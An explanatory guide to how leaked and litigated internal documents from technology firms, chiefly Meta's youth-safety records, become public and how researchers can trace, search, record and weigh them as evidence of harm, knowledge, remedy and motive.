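# What Leaked and Litigated Internal Documents Reveal About Safety and Growth at Technology Firms

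## How internal documents become public and what they are used to prove

Internal documents are records a firm makes for its own use, such as emails, chats, slide decks, research reports, and the reviews in which managers decide what to release. Technology firms write many of these records but publish few. Since 2021, whistleblowers and lawsuits have made large sets of them public, especially from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Readers have mostly wanted to know whether the firms knew their products were hurting people, and whether they withheld protections because they would have slowed growth.

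Outsiders have few ways besides internal documents to learn what happens inside a technology firm. Brian Boland, a former Meta executive, told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that the company was a "black box", meaning that "you don't know what's happening inside of it". Dinzeo (2026) reported in *In US social media trial, Meta’s internal records complicate its youth narrative* that the jurors had by then spent a week looking at Meta's internal documents.

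### The routes out

The quickest route is through a whistleblower, who copies files and takes them to a regulator, a legislature or a newspaper without needing a court's approval. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, did this in 2021. That September, The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories from her files, including evidence that insiders knew Instagram made some teenage girls' body image problems worse. Haugen identified herself publicly several weeks later. Other sources remain anonymous and leak to a reporter, who usually prints extracts and keeps the files, so readers depend on what the source chose to copy and what the reporter chose to print.

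Firms object that leaked research misleads people it wasn't written for. In August 2026, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research, because the analyst had seen in a famous leak how such work gets "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The complaint has some force, since a slide written for colleagues leaves out what they already know. But when Meta tried to supply that context after the 2021 leak by publishing annotated versions of the slides, one of the researchers wrote that the company was "throwing us under the bus", in a private message that became public only because of a later lawsuit.

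Legislatures and state governments can also compel a firm to hand over records. A UK House of Commons committee compelled an app developer visiting London to surrender copies of Facebook emails that a California court had sealed, and published them in December 2018. In the United States, state attorneys general can demand documents before they sue and then quote them in the complaint, often with passages blacked out at first. Tennessee later published its complaint against Meta without redactions. The complaint uses the company's internal studies to argue that young users feel addicted to Instagram.

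Lawsuits produce the most internal documents. In discovery, the stage in which each side must give the other its relevant records, a firm may hand over far more than any employee could copy. Documents also pass from the courts back to lawmakers. In testimony that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) published in May, a witness explained discovery to the senators and attached a selection of unsealed company records.

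### One chat, from request to ruling

A single message illustrates the long path an internal document takes through a lawsuit. A senior researcher at Meta wrote to a colleague, "IG [Instagram] is a drug", and those words are now among the most quoted in the litigation over social media and children.

Discovery starts with written requests in which plaintiffs describe the kinds of records they want. There can be more than a hundred of these requests. In March 2025, Meta and a group of state attorneys general were arguing before a judge about request number 102, as their *Joint Letter Brief on Meta’s Response to State Attorneys Generals’ Request* (2025) shows.

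Nobody reads every file in a firm of Meta's size, so the two sides negotiate which employees' files the firm will search (these employees are called custodians) and which search terms it will use. A judge settles any disagreements. In the federal social media cases, this took regular hearings. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Management Order No. 12* (2024) followed a hearing in November and listed more for each of the next three months. In a separate case over the books Meta used to train its AI models, the judge ordered Meta to run one search string, proposed by the plaintiffs, over the files of 15 custodians. Meta then produced 67 documents, according to the *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion for Leave to Obtain Discovery* (2025). A chat between two people who are not custodians, or one that does not contain the search terms, will probably stay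 inside the firm.

Before a firm hands over documents, its lawyers remove those protected by privilege, which covers confidential communication with lawyers. They can claim privilege too broadly. In March 2026 the plaintiffs said they would seek penalties over more than 73,841 documents that Meta had listed as privileged and then produced months after fact discovery closed, according to Law360's *In re* page on the federal litigation.

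The documents a firm produces go to the opposing lawyers, not to the public. A protective order, usually drafted by both sides, lets each side mark records as confidential and restricts who may see them. The California state cases have their own protective order, which covers trade secrets and personal health information, among other things. A document can keep its confidentiality marking after it becomes public. The *Lembke Report* (2026), by the addiction specialist Anna Lembke, still carries the words "Confidential — Subject to Protective Order", though anyone can now read it on an advocacy group's website.

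Lawyers then question employees about the records in depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial. The researcher who wrote "IG is a drug" said in a deposition that the comments were sarcastic. Katzenberger (2025), in *‘We’re basically pushers’*, reported that both the chat and that answer came out in a 5,807-page filing in Los Angeles in November 2025. A federal judge had ordered the contents unsealed on October 30. But most of the underlying documents appeared only as snippets, many stayed sealed, and redactions hid some of the senders' names.

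A week later lawyers for the school districts quoted the chat in the federal case. In the version Katzenberger printed, a second employee had answered the researcher: "LOL, I mean, all social media. We're basically pushers." In the *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the lawyers joined the two remarks with an ellipsis and credited them to "Meta researchers". The Senate witness of May 2026 credited the joined quotation to "a Meta employee", which made an exchange between two colleagues look like one person's admission. Meta's general response was that the filing relied on "cherry-picked quotes". The company has a point about this quotation, although sarcasm does not prove that the writers thought the comparison false.

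Secondhand quotations can mislead more seriously than that. An expert in the same filing quoted a TikTok document as comparing the firm's product for American children to opium. TikTok replied that the document only reported a comparison other people had made, and that the comparison was false. Settling such a dispute requires reading the exhibit itself.

### When a court may keep a filing secret

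The plaintiffs' brief opposed a motion for summary judgment, in which a party asks the judge to decide a claim without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. The kind of motion strongly affects what can be kept secret. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group*, Owens (2016) set out the rule for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California.

During discovery, a judge may protect records for "good cause", such as sparing a party embarrassment or undue expense, and the public has no presumed right to see them. The same test applies to records attached to a motion in a dispute over discovery. Once a party attaches a record to a motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case, a strong presumption of public access applies. This includes motions for summary judgment, which can take the place of a trial. Anyone who wants to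 keep the record secret must then show "compelling reasons", which can include harm to a firm's competitive standing, and the judge must state the facts behind those reasons and weigh them against the public's interest.

Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented, arguing that the ruling weakened the protective orders firms rely on when they hand over records. A firm that cannot count on confidentiality has more reason to fight each request. Other appeals courts word their tests differently, so the same document might stay sealed elsewhere.

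The rule had clear effects in the Meta litigation. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the number of Meta's sealing requests "shocking" and "ridiculous", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*. Three days later, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she refused to seal any material cited in the order merely because a party called it confidential or proprietary. She allowed employees' names and email addresses to stay hidden where both sides agreed, and left the remaining disputes for later.

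That order also cites the chat. The judge repeated "IG is a drug", but cited the chat mainly for a less-noticed line in which the writer says that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "doesn't want to hear it" and "freaked out" when the writer brought up dopamine in a review. The judge treated this as evidence of what an executive had been told.

At trial, the last step, a document becomes an exhibit and a witness is questioned about it. In August 2026 a federal jury in Oakland saw a passage on how Meta responds to regulators: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said several times that he did not remember whether he had written it, according to Ortutay (2026), *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*. Meta settled with 29 states during the trial, but the unsealing continued. In October newly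 unredacted records showed an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worse mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

### The main troves

Tobacco litigation is the model for using lawsuits to make internal documents public. Lawsuits by Minnesota and others forced cigarette makers to release more than 27 million pages, and a public depository for them opened in Minneapolis in 1998. When a pilot experiment at Meta gave unwelcome results, one employee made the comparison, asking whether hiding them would "look like tobacco companies doing research" and then keeping it to themselves.

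Haugen's files are far fewer. GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, a guide for investigative journalists, describes the portion that an anonymous sender gave to a Harvard laboratory in November 2021. That portion contains about 20,000 images from more than 800 documents, and Harvard opened it to the public as a searchable archive in 2023.

The largest recent collection of internal documents comes from two sets of consolidated cases, one in federal court in Oakland and one in California state court in Los Angeles. Families, school districts and states accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of designing their products to addict young people. Bloomberg Law's *‘Massive Legal Siege’ Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025) put the total at millions of pages.

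Suits against AI developers are newer and have made far fewer internal documents public. They include a case brought by authors over Meta's training data and Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which revealed emails among OpenAI's founders. The Knight-Georgetown Institute and its partners run a tracker of hundreds of technology cases, including these.

### Four claims inside one charge

People who cite these documents usually make a single accusation. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the young woman who sued in Los Angeles, said that Instagram's executives had "made a conscious decision to put growth over" safety, as ABC 17 News reported. The short version is that the firm knew and chose growth. That sentence packs together four claims:

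1. The product caused harm.
2. People with authority in the firm knew it.
3. A workable remedy was available.
4. The firm refused or delayed that remedy for the sake of growth.

A document can be strong evidence for one of these and worthless for the others. "IG is a drug" shows what a researcher said about Instagram, perhaps in jest, but not what Instagram does to a fourteen-year-old.

Proving harm requires evidence about cause, ideally from an experiment. Meta ran a small one, the pilot that prompted the tobacco remark. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to the school districts' brief. Meta halted the project, arguing that news coverage of the company had biased the answers. In any case, an average effect would not show what happened to a particular person. In Los Angeles, Meta argued that the jury had to decide whether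 Instagram was a substantial factor in one plaintiff's troubles, which had begun before she used it.

Proving knowledge takes different evidence, such as who received an email, who attended a meeting, and what an executive admitted under oath. Meta argued that what some employees believed does not show what its public speakers knew. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that individual knowledge mattered but found enough evidence of it for a jury, including a 2019 email to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with Mosseri copied. Zuckerberg had also agreed in a deposition that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. That admission is significant but limited, because one internal definition of the term is a reported lack of control that people *perceive* to harm their lives. An executive could know of such reports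 and still doubt that the product was the cause.

The claim about a remedy gets the least attention. Instagram's "take a break" feature, for example, prompts people to stop after a long spell of scrolling. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on the mental well-being team, testified in Oakland that the team wanted it switched on automatically for younger teens, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is on by default. Meta later made it the default for teenagers, so the change was technically possible. Whether it would have helped is less clear. Another internal document suggested that such tools "weren't effective at reducing behaviors", though a tool is unlikely to be effective if few people switch it on. Some harms may have no good remedy. Latanya Sweeney, who leads the Harvard archive, has said of content moderation on very large platforms that "we don't have the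 technology, we don't have the know-how".

The remaining question is motive. Volichenko said the team did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", the metrics being how long and how often people use Meta's products. This testimony is very direct, but it comes from a former employee who left in disagreement, and a written decision from the person who refused would be stronger evidence. Firms also have other reasons for refusing a change. Good Morning America reported that Mosseri testified to a trade-off between "safety and speech" and pointed to users who dislike it when Instagram removes or changes features. Proving motive requires ruling out such reasons, or at least showing that they were not decisive.

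### Why a trade-off is not yet wrongdoing

Proof that a firm gave up some safety to keep some growth does not by itself show that the firm did wrong, because every product carries some risk. A carmaker could prevent deaths by building cars that cannot exceed twenty miles an hour, but almost nobody thinks it must. If a social network removed every feature a dangerous person might misuse, strangers would have no way to meet on it.

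Judging a firm therefore depends largely on how much safety it gave up for how much growth, and on whether it was honest about that tradeoff. The states that sued Meta made separate claims of unfair design, which concerns the tradeoff itself, and deception, which concerns what Meta told the public. The claims are separate because a firm might lie about a defensible tradeoff or be candid about a reckless one. The law can also prohibit a choice altogether, which is why the passage about accepting a fine is more troubling than an ordinary cost-benefit memo.

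Mosseri has openly defended the idea of balance. In deposition video played at a New Mexico trial, lawyers asked him why Instagram kept recommending teenagers' accounts to adults despite concern about sexual exploitation. Fortune (2026) reported his answer that the company believed in "proportional risk mitigation" and had tried to identify potentially risky adults and stop suggesting teenagers' accounts to them. The principle is hard to fault. Whether this mitigation was good enough depends on how many dangerous adults the filter missed and what Instagram would have lost by ending such recommendations altogether.

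## Finding the documents and recording where each came from

The documents needed to check Mosseri's defense are in university archives, in court dockets and on campaigners' websites. The people who assembled these collections had different reasons.

### Where to look

Public health researchers have the best archive of internal company documents. The University of California, San Francisco founded the UCSF Industry Documents Library in 2002 to hold the millions of documents that lawsuits had forced out of tobacco companies. The library collects documents from industries that affect public health and lets anyone read them for free. It now has more than 26 million from makers of tobacco, drugs, chemicals, food and fossil fuels, according to Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*. It has no collection on technology firms, but settlements could supply one. In 2023, the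 e-cigarette maker Juul Labs settled with six states and the District of Columbia on terms that made more than two million of its internal documents public.

The closest equivalent for a technology firm is Harvard's FBarchive, which holds part of Frances Haugen's files. Latanya Sweeney's team built it to help researchers, journalists and policymakers see how platforms make decisions, according to GIJN. Anyone with a free account can search it. The team added a glossary because Facebook's employees had their own vocabulary. For example, they called a years-long fall in the number of posts the "audience problem". The team also blacked out the names of most people below top management. This protects engineers who never expected to be quoted, but makes it harder to tell whether a remark came from a new hire or from someone who ran a team.

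Jonathan Haidt of New York University helped compile a catalogue of Meta's internal studies, which saves readers from searching for them in thousands of pages of exhibits. But Haidt, the professor whom Meta wanted other academics to disavow, is a party to the argument. The catalogue is useful for finding studies, but readers also need to look elsewhere for any it lacks.

Most of the newer documents are in court dockets, the numbered lists of filings that clerks keep to run each case. Dockets aren't arranged by subject. In the federal social media litigation, the plaintiffs' main brief is number 2480. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's page for the case shows that the plaintiffs' lawyers filed batch after batch of "partially unsealed" exhibits to that brief in late March 2026, under titles that give little more than exhibit numbers. One is YouTube's Exhibit 1062.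 The lawyers had already filed an Exhibit 1062 in January under a different docket number, so readers can't tell which version a writer means by "Exhibit 1062" alone.

Searching one docket is not enough, either. MLex (2026) reported that many of the Meta documents the federal jury saw in August 2026 had not been evidence at that year's trials in Los Angeles, New Mexico and Tennessee. One was a 2023 chat in which Instagram staff seemed upset that company lawyers had cut a line about teens and parents being "worried about social media".

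Advocacy groups sort the documents that courts release unsorted. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) opened a website of trial evidence in February, and its director said she hoped the evidence would move lawmakers to act. *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), which the group published a week earlier, lists many newly unsealed exhibits with docket numbers, dates and quotations. The list is useful and sometimes scrupulous. For example, its entry on a 2018 Facebook document that links use of the site to lower well-being includes the document's statement that the effect reverses when researchers follow people over time.

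The headline about addicting teenagers is less carefully worded, and seems to be based on an email about winning them as users. In the list, the words "top priority" appear in a 2016 email about Meta: "the top priority for the company in H1 2017 is teens".

### From one search term to a set of documents

Tobacco researchers had to learn to search millions of pages that nobody had organized for them. They call their method snowball searching because each useful document leads to further searches.

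For *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'*, the first author began in September 2016 with a single search term, "Americans with Disabilities Act". The author then searched for the people, organizations and lawsuits named in the relevant results, and also read neighboring documents. Lawyers stamp each page they hand over with a running number, called a Bates number, so pages with adjacent numbers may well come from the same file. The searches ended in November, when they no longer turned up anything new. They had produced about 5,300 documents, many of them irrelevant.

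Searching by names and project titles helps because firms do not always use the obvious word. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson used code terms for menthol, including "Kintolly" and "Polar Bear", so a search for "menthol" would miss any memo that used only those terms. A search for "addiction" in Meta's files could also miss research on "problematic use".

A search for a common term can return tens of thousands of results. Researchers then typically read the first 50 to 350, according to *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants*. The tobacco archive ranked results by how often the term appeared per page, which pushed short memos up the list and long reports down. Sorting the same results by date and reading some from each decade partly corrects for this.

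Deciding when to stop is harder. Ideally, researchers stop when different searches keep returning the same documents, which they call saturation. In practice, they also track how many relevant documents each batch of results contains. If the first 50 results contain two, the next 50 contain one and the next 50 contain none, a researcher will often skip further down the list, read another 50, and stop if none of those are relevant either. This can't prove that nothing is left, and no search can find documents the archive never received. Setting the stopping rule in advance still helps, because someone who expects to find evidence of guilt will be tempted to stop once they find it.

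A log lets other people repeat the search. For *Hiding in the Shadows*, about Philip Morris's campaign against laws requiring it to disclose ingredients, the lead author reported the number of results for each search term, including 2,001 for "ingredient disclosure and strategy" and 11,963 for "ingredient disclosure policy and state". The log should include searches that found nothing, since there may be no other record of them.

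Duplicates take up a lot of a reader's time. In a search of the tobacco archive for one Philip Morris employee's name and "menthol", at least 647 of the 2,798 results were copies. But near-copies can differ in important ways. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* kept one copy of each exact duplicate, but both versions if one had handwritten notes or tracked changes. Annotations also matter in technology firms' documents. The Tech Oversight Project lists a 2021 YouTube slide deck with editors' comments and quotes from it: "How are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?" A reader needs to find out whether that line was on the slide or in a comment, because a team's presentation carries more weight than one colleague's aside.

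It also helps to have more than one reader. For *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*, Jack Garry did the searching and screening, and Jim McCambridge read what remained. Dividing the work this way doesn't test whether two readers would judge the same document alike. A stricter approach is for two people to separately assign the same documents to categories, such as "shows knowledge of harm", and then compare results. If they often disagree, the category is probably too vague to support a conclusion.

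Finally, researchers check the documents against outside records. The disability study used Congressional hearings and votes. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a study of Philip Morris's programs to help smokers quit, used archived copies of the company's websites, as well as the sites of groups it had funded, partly to check whether the programs had run. For a technology firm, old help pages and release notes can show whether a feature described in an internal slide reached users.

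Snowball searching works less well in a court docket than in the tobacco archive, where a researcher can usually look up the next Bates number. A docket holds only what someone attached to a filing, and the lawyers usually keep the neighboring pages.

### How researchers have used the method

Many early users of the tobacco documents said little about their methods. Of 173 health papers that cited the documents between 1995 and 2004, 110 relied on them as a main source. About 80% of those 110 gave some information on how the researchers had searched the documents, but only half gave any on how they had analyzed them, even with analysis defined generously. Only a third mentioned any limitations. The other 63 papers generally cited one or two documents in passing, and just over half of them used those documents to make a sweeping statement about the whole industry, the same mistake people make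 when they quote a single chat as the view of Meta. Reporting improved over the decade.

Few researchers outside tobacco had tried the method. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, looked for health studies that drew on any company's internal documents. Their first search returned about two million citations, so they searched again with narrower terms. They found 361 articles, the latest from April 2011. Of these, 325 used tobacco documents and 20 used documents from drug companies. In 97% of the articles, the documents came from litigation.

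Wieland and colleagues concluded that other industries needed well-indexed archives like the tobacco one, and funding for the research. Their numbers are consistent with the archive and funding explaining why tobacco documents have been studied more, though tobacco companies may simply have written down more worth studying. Only 73 of the articles used quantitative data from a company's own studies. Most of the rest of the evidence came from memos, letters and similar documents, which are better for showing what people thought than what a product did.

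### What computers can add

Risi points out in *Ngrams Against Agnotology* that tobacco historians have more than 14 million documents, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Counting words across them can show patterns that a person reading one document at a time would miss.

Risi and Proctor, in *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*, tried this on courtroom speeches. They took 318 closing arguments from 159 Florida trials, held between 2008 and 2016, in which smokers or their families had sued cigarette makers. Each side's speeches came to more than ten million words. They used two measures:

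- The frequency score is the plaintiffs' rate of using a word divided by the sum of both sides' rates. A score of 0.5 means that both sides used it equally often, and 0.8 means that the plaintiffs used it four times as often.
- The Mann-Whitney score is the chance that a randomly chosen plaintiff's speech uses the word more often than a randomly chosen defense speech.

"Customer" had a frequency score of 0.94, against 0.44 for "smoker". Risi and Proctor argue that the defense avoided "customer" because it ties the smoker to a company. One lawyer's verbal habit can distort the frequency score. The Mann-Whitney score is more robust because it depends on how consistently a word appears across trials. Plaintiffs used "they" only about twice as often as the defense, but the word's Mann-Whitney score was 0.96 because nearly all of the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly talked about what "they", the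 companies, had done.

These were lawyers' speeches, but a researcher could use the same measures to compare Meta's internal research with its public statements and see which words appear only in the research. Someone still has to interpret the counts. The tobacco industry had long called smoking a free choice, yet "free choice" appeared 450 times in the plaintiffs' speeches and only 32 times in the defense's. The plaintiffs' lawyers were often quoting an admission in a 1980 industry document that this defense fails if the smoker is addicted.

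Language models can now do much of the searching and coding. A model can search by meaning, so a query about compulsive use can turn up a chat that never uses the word "compulsive". It can also record the date, sender and topic of thousands of documents and sort them into categories a researcher has defined. But models make errors that a keyword search does not. They may credit a remark to the wrong person, take a joke literally, or invent a quotation. They may also mistake an opinion the writer is reporting for the writer's own, as TikTok accused a human expert of doing with the opium comparison. Invented quotations are the easiest to catch, since a simple program can check whether the words are in the file. Someone usually has to read the document to catch the other errors.

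To estimate how many relevant documents a model missed, a researcher has to read some of those it rejected. Suppose a model rejects 30,000 documents and a person reads a random 300 of them. If three are relevant, that is 1%, which suggests that the model missed about 300 in all. Even if none are relevant, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% with a sample of that size.

### A ladder of sources

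Readers often meet an internal document secondhand or thirdhand. It helps to rank sources by how much of the original they show:

1. The full document, with its date, sender, recipients and attachments.
2. An excerpt in a court exhibit.
3. A quotation in an opponent's brief.
4. A news report of the brief.

At each step away from the original document, someone chooses again what to include. In October 2026, for example, Meta filed 106 pages of excerpts from the deposition of James Beldock, its witness on how it downloaded pirated books, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026). The authors suing Meta had filed the full transcript under seal. The excerpts are Beldock's own sworn words, but they omit the questions and answers in between. A brief is further from the original because lawyers write it to win. A quotation may have lost important words by the time it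 reaches a newspaper. Egypt Independent, for instance, printed the "IG is a drug" chat with the two remarks joined by an ellipsis, as in the plaintiffs' brief.

PayAuthors, which tracks lawsuits over AI companies' use of pirated books, grades its news by who is speaking. It separates court rulings, a company's filings about itself, a defendant's arguments, plaintiffs' filings, allegations in a complaint, and press reports. The speaker is worth recording alongside the rung on the ladder, because even a short excerpt can contain a damaging admission by the company, and a complete document may be only a junior employee's guess.

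### Tracing quotations from TIME to the exhibits

In November 2025, TIME magazine reported on the plaintiffs' brief in the federal case. The underlying documents were still under seal, so TIME's readers saw only what a journalist had selected from the lawyers' own selection. On January 20, 2026, the plaintiffs filed partially unsealed exhibits, which let people begin to check those selections against the documents.

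One of TIME's quotations, given without a date, was about the need to optimize for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk in the middle of Chemistry". It comes from Exhibit 373, an email that The Tech Oversight Project's list dates to February 7, 2015, more than ten years before TIME quoted it. The subject line is "Re: Teens Council" and the sentence begins "We learned", which suggests that the writer may have been passing on something teenagers had told the company. The email still reflects badly on the company, because the writer treats phone use in class as something to design for. But an old email that may relay teenagers' feedback is weaker evidence of a settled policy than the quotation seemed to be on its own.

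The "IG is a drug" chat is Exhibit 74. The list dates it to September 10, 2020, and quotes more of it than TIME does, starting with "Oh my gosh yall". That casual opening fits the researcher's later testimony that the remark was sarcastic, though people also write that way when they are serious.

The brief claimed that Instagram had a 17-strike rule for accounts involved in sex trafficking. The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter, *New Smoking Gun Meta Docs, the AI Super PAC Preemption Machine*, described this as a "17-strike system for sexual predators and child traffickers". None of the Meta exhibits in the group's January list is about that rule, so a reader who wanted to check it would have to go through the depositions and the exhibits that came out later, including the March batches. The list does cover the two quotations, but only as a guide to the exhibits themselves, which are in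 docket entry 2648.

### A record sheet

Researchers save a lot of trouble by filling in a record for each document when they find it. For *Designing a tobacco counter-marketing campaign for African American youth*, the team recorded each document's date, title, author, company, link and retrieval date, the search terms used to find it, and a short summary. Documents from lawsuits need several more entries, mainly because the same exhibit can exist in several versions. The right-hand column below shows a partly completed record for the 2015 email.

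| What to note | Example |
|---|---|
| Firm, type of document, date | Meta (then Facebook); email; February 7, 2015 |
| Title or subject | "Re: Teens Council" |
| Sender and recipients, with their jobs | To fill in from the exhibit |
| Exact words, with what comes before and after | "We learned one of the things we need to optimize for…"; add the rest of the exchange |
| How it became public | Discovery, then an exhibit to the plaintiffs' brief |
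| Case, docket number, exhibit number | Federal social media litigation (MDL 3047); docket 2648; Amended Exhibit 373 |
| Version and redactions | Partially unsealed, filed January 20, 2026; look for later versions |
| Rung on the ladder | Quotation in an advocacy group's list, until someone reads the exhibit |
| Who selected it, and for what purpose | Plaintiffs' lawyers, to defeat a motion for summary judgment; then campaigners |
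| Which claim it bears on | Motive; it is not evidence that the product caused harm |
| The firm's reply | A general complaint of "cherry-picked quotes"; look for a specific reply |
| Outside checks | Did Facebook change anything to encourage phone use in class? |
| Search term, link, date of retrieval, reader's name | To fill in on finding it |
| Second reader's coding, and any disagreement | To fill in after a separate reading |

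## Reading a single document: who wrote it, for whom, and what it decided

A record sheet shows where a document came from, but not how much it proves. To judge that, readers need to know who wrote it, when, for whom, and how senior the writer was. They also need to know what kind of document it is, whether it is a draft, what question the writer was answering, who replied, and what the firm did next.

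### Author, audience and date

The author of a passage in a firm's files may not work for the firm. In the YouTube email chain that the plaintiffs filed as Exhibit 1062, a suggestion that parents limit screen time before school came from an educator, according to The Tech Oversight Project.

If the author is an employee, rank matters because a senior person's opinion can decide what happens. In February 2016 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an email that telling parents and teachers about teenagers' live videos would "probably ruin the product from the start", as Katzenberger reported. Because he was chief executive, this may have been close to an instruction, whereas a junior engineer's email would have been one view among many. Zuckerberg did go on to call his conclusion a "guess". Meta now points to parental controls on Facebook Live as evidence that it puts safety first.

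People also describe the same thing differently to different readers. In the order that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited an internal document that presented Instagram's time-limit tools as part of a "public affairs strategy to improve parental alignment". She thought this supported the states' theory that the tools were a publicity stunt. But a public affairs team would describe almost any feature by its effect on the company's reputation. If such a team wrote the document, messages among the people who designed the tools would be better evidence of why Meta built them.

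A document's date is the easiest thing to check and can rule out an inference. In 2018 Meta told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. The emails the judge cited to show what Zuckerberg knew are from 2019, so they can't show that anyone was lying to the BBC a year earlier. They are more relevant to what Meta's executives told Congress in 2021.

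### What each kind of document can prove

| Kind of document | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat between colleagues | What one employee believed, or was willing to joke about | Whether the belief was true, and whether anyone senior heard it |
| Email to an executive | Notice: someone put the information in front of a person with authority | Whether the executive read it or believed it |
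| Research deck | A finding, and that the firm had it | Whether the study was sound |
| Goals document | What managers told teams to increase | What they would give up to get it |
| Launch decision | A choice, and sometimes the reason for it | Whether the rejected option would have worked |
| Deposition | What a witness admits under oath | Whatever the lawyer did not ask |

Goals documents deserve more attention than they get, because managers write them for their staff to act on. In 2021 a senator asked Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, whether the business model depended on keeping more people on its services for longer. Davis answered that this "is not actually how we build our products". The states have since produced company documents that set goals including a 12% increase in time spent and described American teenagers as "key". If those goals applied when Davis answered, they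 are better evidence against the answer than an engineer's complaint would be.

Internal research presentations can show that safety and growth do not always conflict. Instagram staff reported in a 2023 presentation that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This finding gave Meta a commercial reason to reduce problematic use.

A launch decision can bear on several claims. In their complaint, 33 states alleged that Zuckerberg vetoed a ban on image filters that imitate plastic surgery, even though 21 independent experts had warned of "severe impacts" on adolescents and people with eating disorders. If the decision record confirms this, it would show that a remedy was available and Zuckerberg rejected it. If he had seen the warnings, it would also show that he knew about the risks the experts described. His motive might still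 be unclear, since an executive can reject a ban to protect growth or because he thinks adults should be free to alter their own pictures. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* described the complaint rather than the decision record. Meta did not answer Axios' specific questions about its discussions of the filters.

### Drafts, replies and what happened next

A draft may contain ideas that nobody adopted. A 2018 Instagram document lays out the launch of a high school directory, but its title includes the words "working draft". The document is good evidence that someone planned the directory, but not that Instagram released it.

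Drafts are most useful beside the final version. When Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in the states' trial, he was asked about messages concerning a July 2023 presentation on young people's well-being, prepared for him and other leaders. In the messages, employees discussed changes made after Meta's in-house lawyers reviewed the slides, and mentioned "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files", according to the Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit exposure to teen safety concerns*. Comparing the draft with the final slides would show how what the executives received differed from what the staff had wanted to tell them. Lawyers sometimes cut a claim because it goes beyond the evidence, so a reader needs to compare the two versions before deciding that a cut was concealment.

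It also helps to know what prompted a document. Someone whose manager asks for a list of everything that could go wrong will write an alarming list. One Meta employee, reacting to a colleague's presentation, wrote that "some of our users are addicted to our products" and that this was clear from "what's presented here". A reader who wants to know whether users were addicted needs the presentation, because the comment shows only that one employee found it convincing.

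A reply can be much stronger evidence that an executive knew about something than a name on the "cc" line, because executives receive far more email than they can read. In March 2017, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, asked for the full text of an article that described middle schoolers as a "rabid" audience for Snapchat, which does not allow children under 13. His request showed that he had noticed the subject.

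The file often omits what the firm did afterward. The Tech Oversight Project lists a 2023 Snap slide of possible design changes to address negative perceptions of young people's social media use, and says Snap adopted few or none of them. A reader can check this against Snapchat's later releases. Even if it's right, product teams abandon most ideas for ordinary reasons, so a reader would still need the discussion in which someone rejected these changes to learn why.

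### Four documents from one court order

The June 2026 order is a good place to practice, because the judge quoted many documents briefly and gave a docket number for each. At that stage she had to read the evidence in the states' favor, so she could quote a document without finding that it proved anything.

The researcher's message in the "drug" chat shows what one employee believed, or at least said to a colleague. The line about Mosseri and dopamine is secondhand evidence of knowledge. The slides from that review, or the memory of someone else who was there, would be stronger evidence. In a less famous line, the writer complained of "top down directives" aimed at "making sure people keep coming back for more". This bears on motive, but it is an employee's opinion of what management wanted, and the directives themselves would be much better evidence. The quoted lines don't settle questions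 of harm or remedy.

The 2019 email to Zuckerberg is better evidence of knowledge because it has a date and a recipient with the power to act. The judge said it contained statistics on problematic use and "increasing scientific evidence" that Facebook had a negative effect on well-being. She took the internal definition of problematic use, which rests on what users report, from the same docket entry, so Zuckerberg may well have received it with the statistics. Someone sent him more research on the subject that year, which makes it less likely that he missed it altogether. The email gave notice of evidence for harm, but a reader still has to examine that evidence. The order quotes no reply from Zuckerberg and mentions no proposal that he turned down.

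Zuckerberg's deposition admission about problematic use removes most of the doubt about whether the information reached Meta's leadership. But he said only "Yes" to a question worded by a lawyer. The lawyer asked about Meta rather than Zuckerberg personally, and did not specify a year or how many users make a meaningful portion. The judge cited four lines of the transcript, and the next few questions may have filled some of these gaps. The answer supports the claim of knowledge but leaves the other three claims open.

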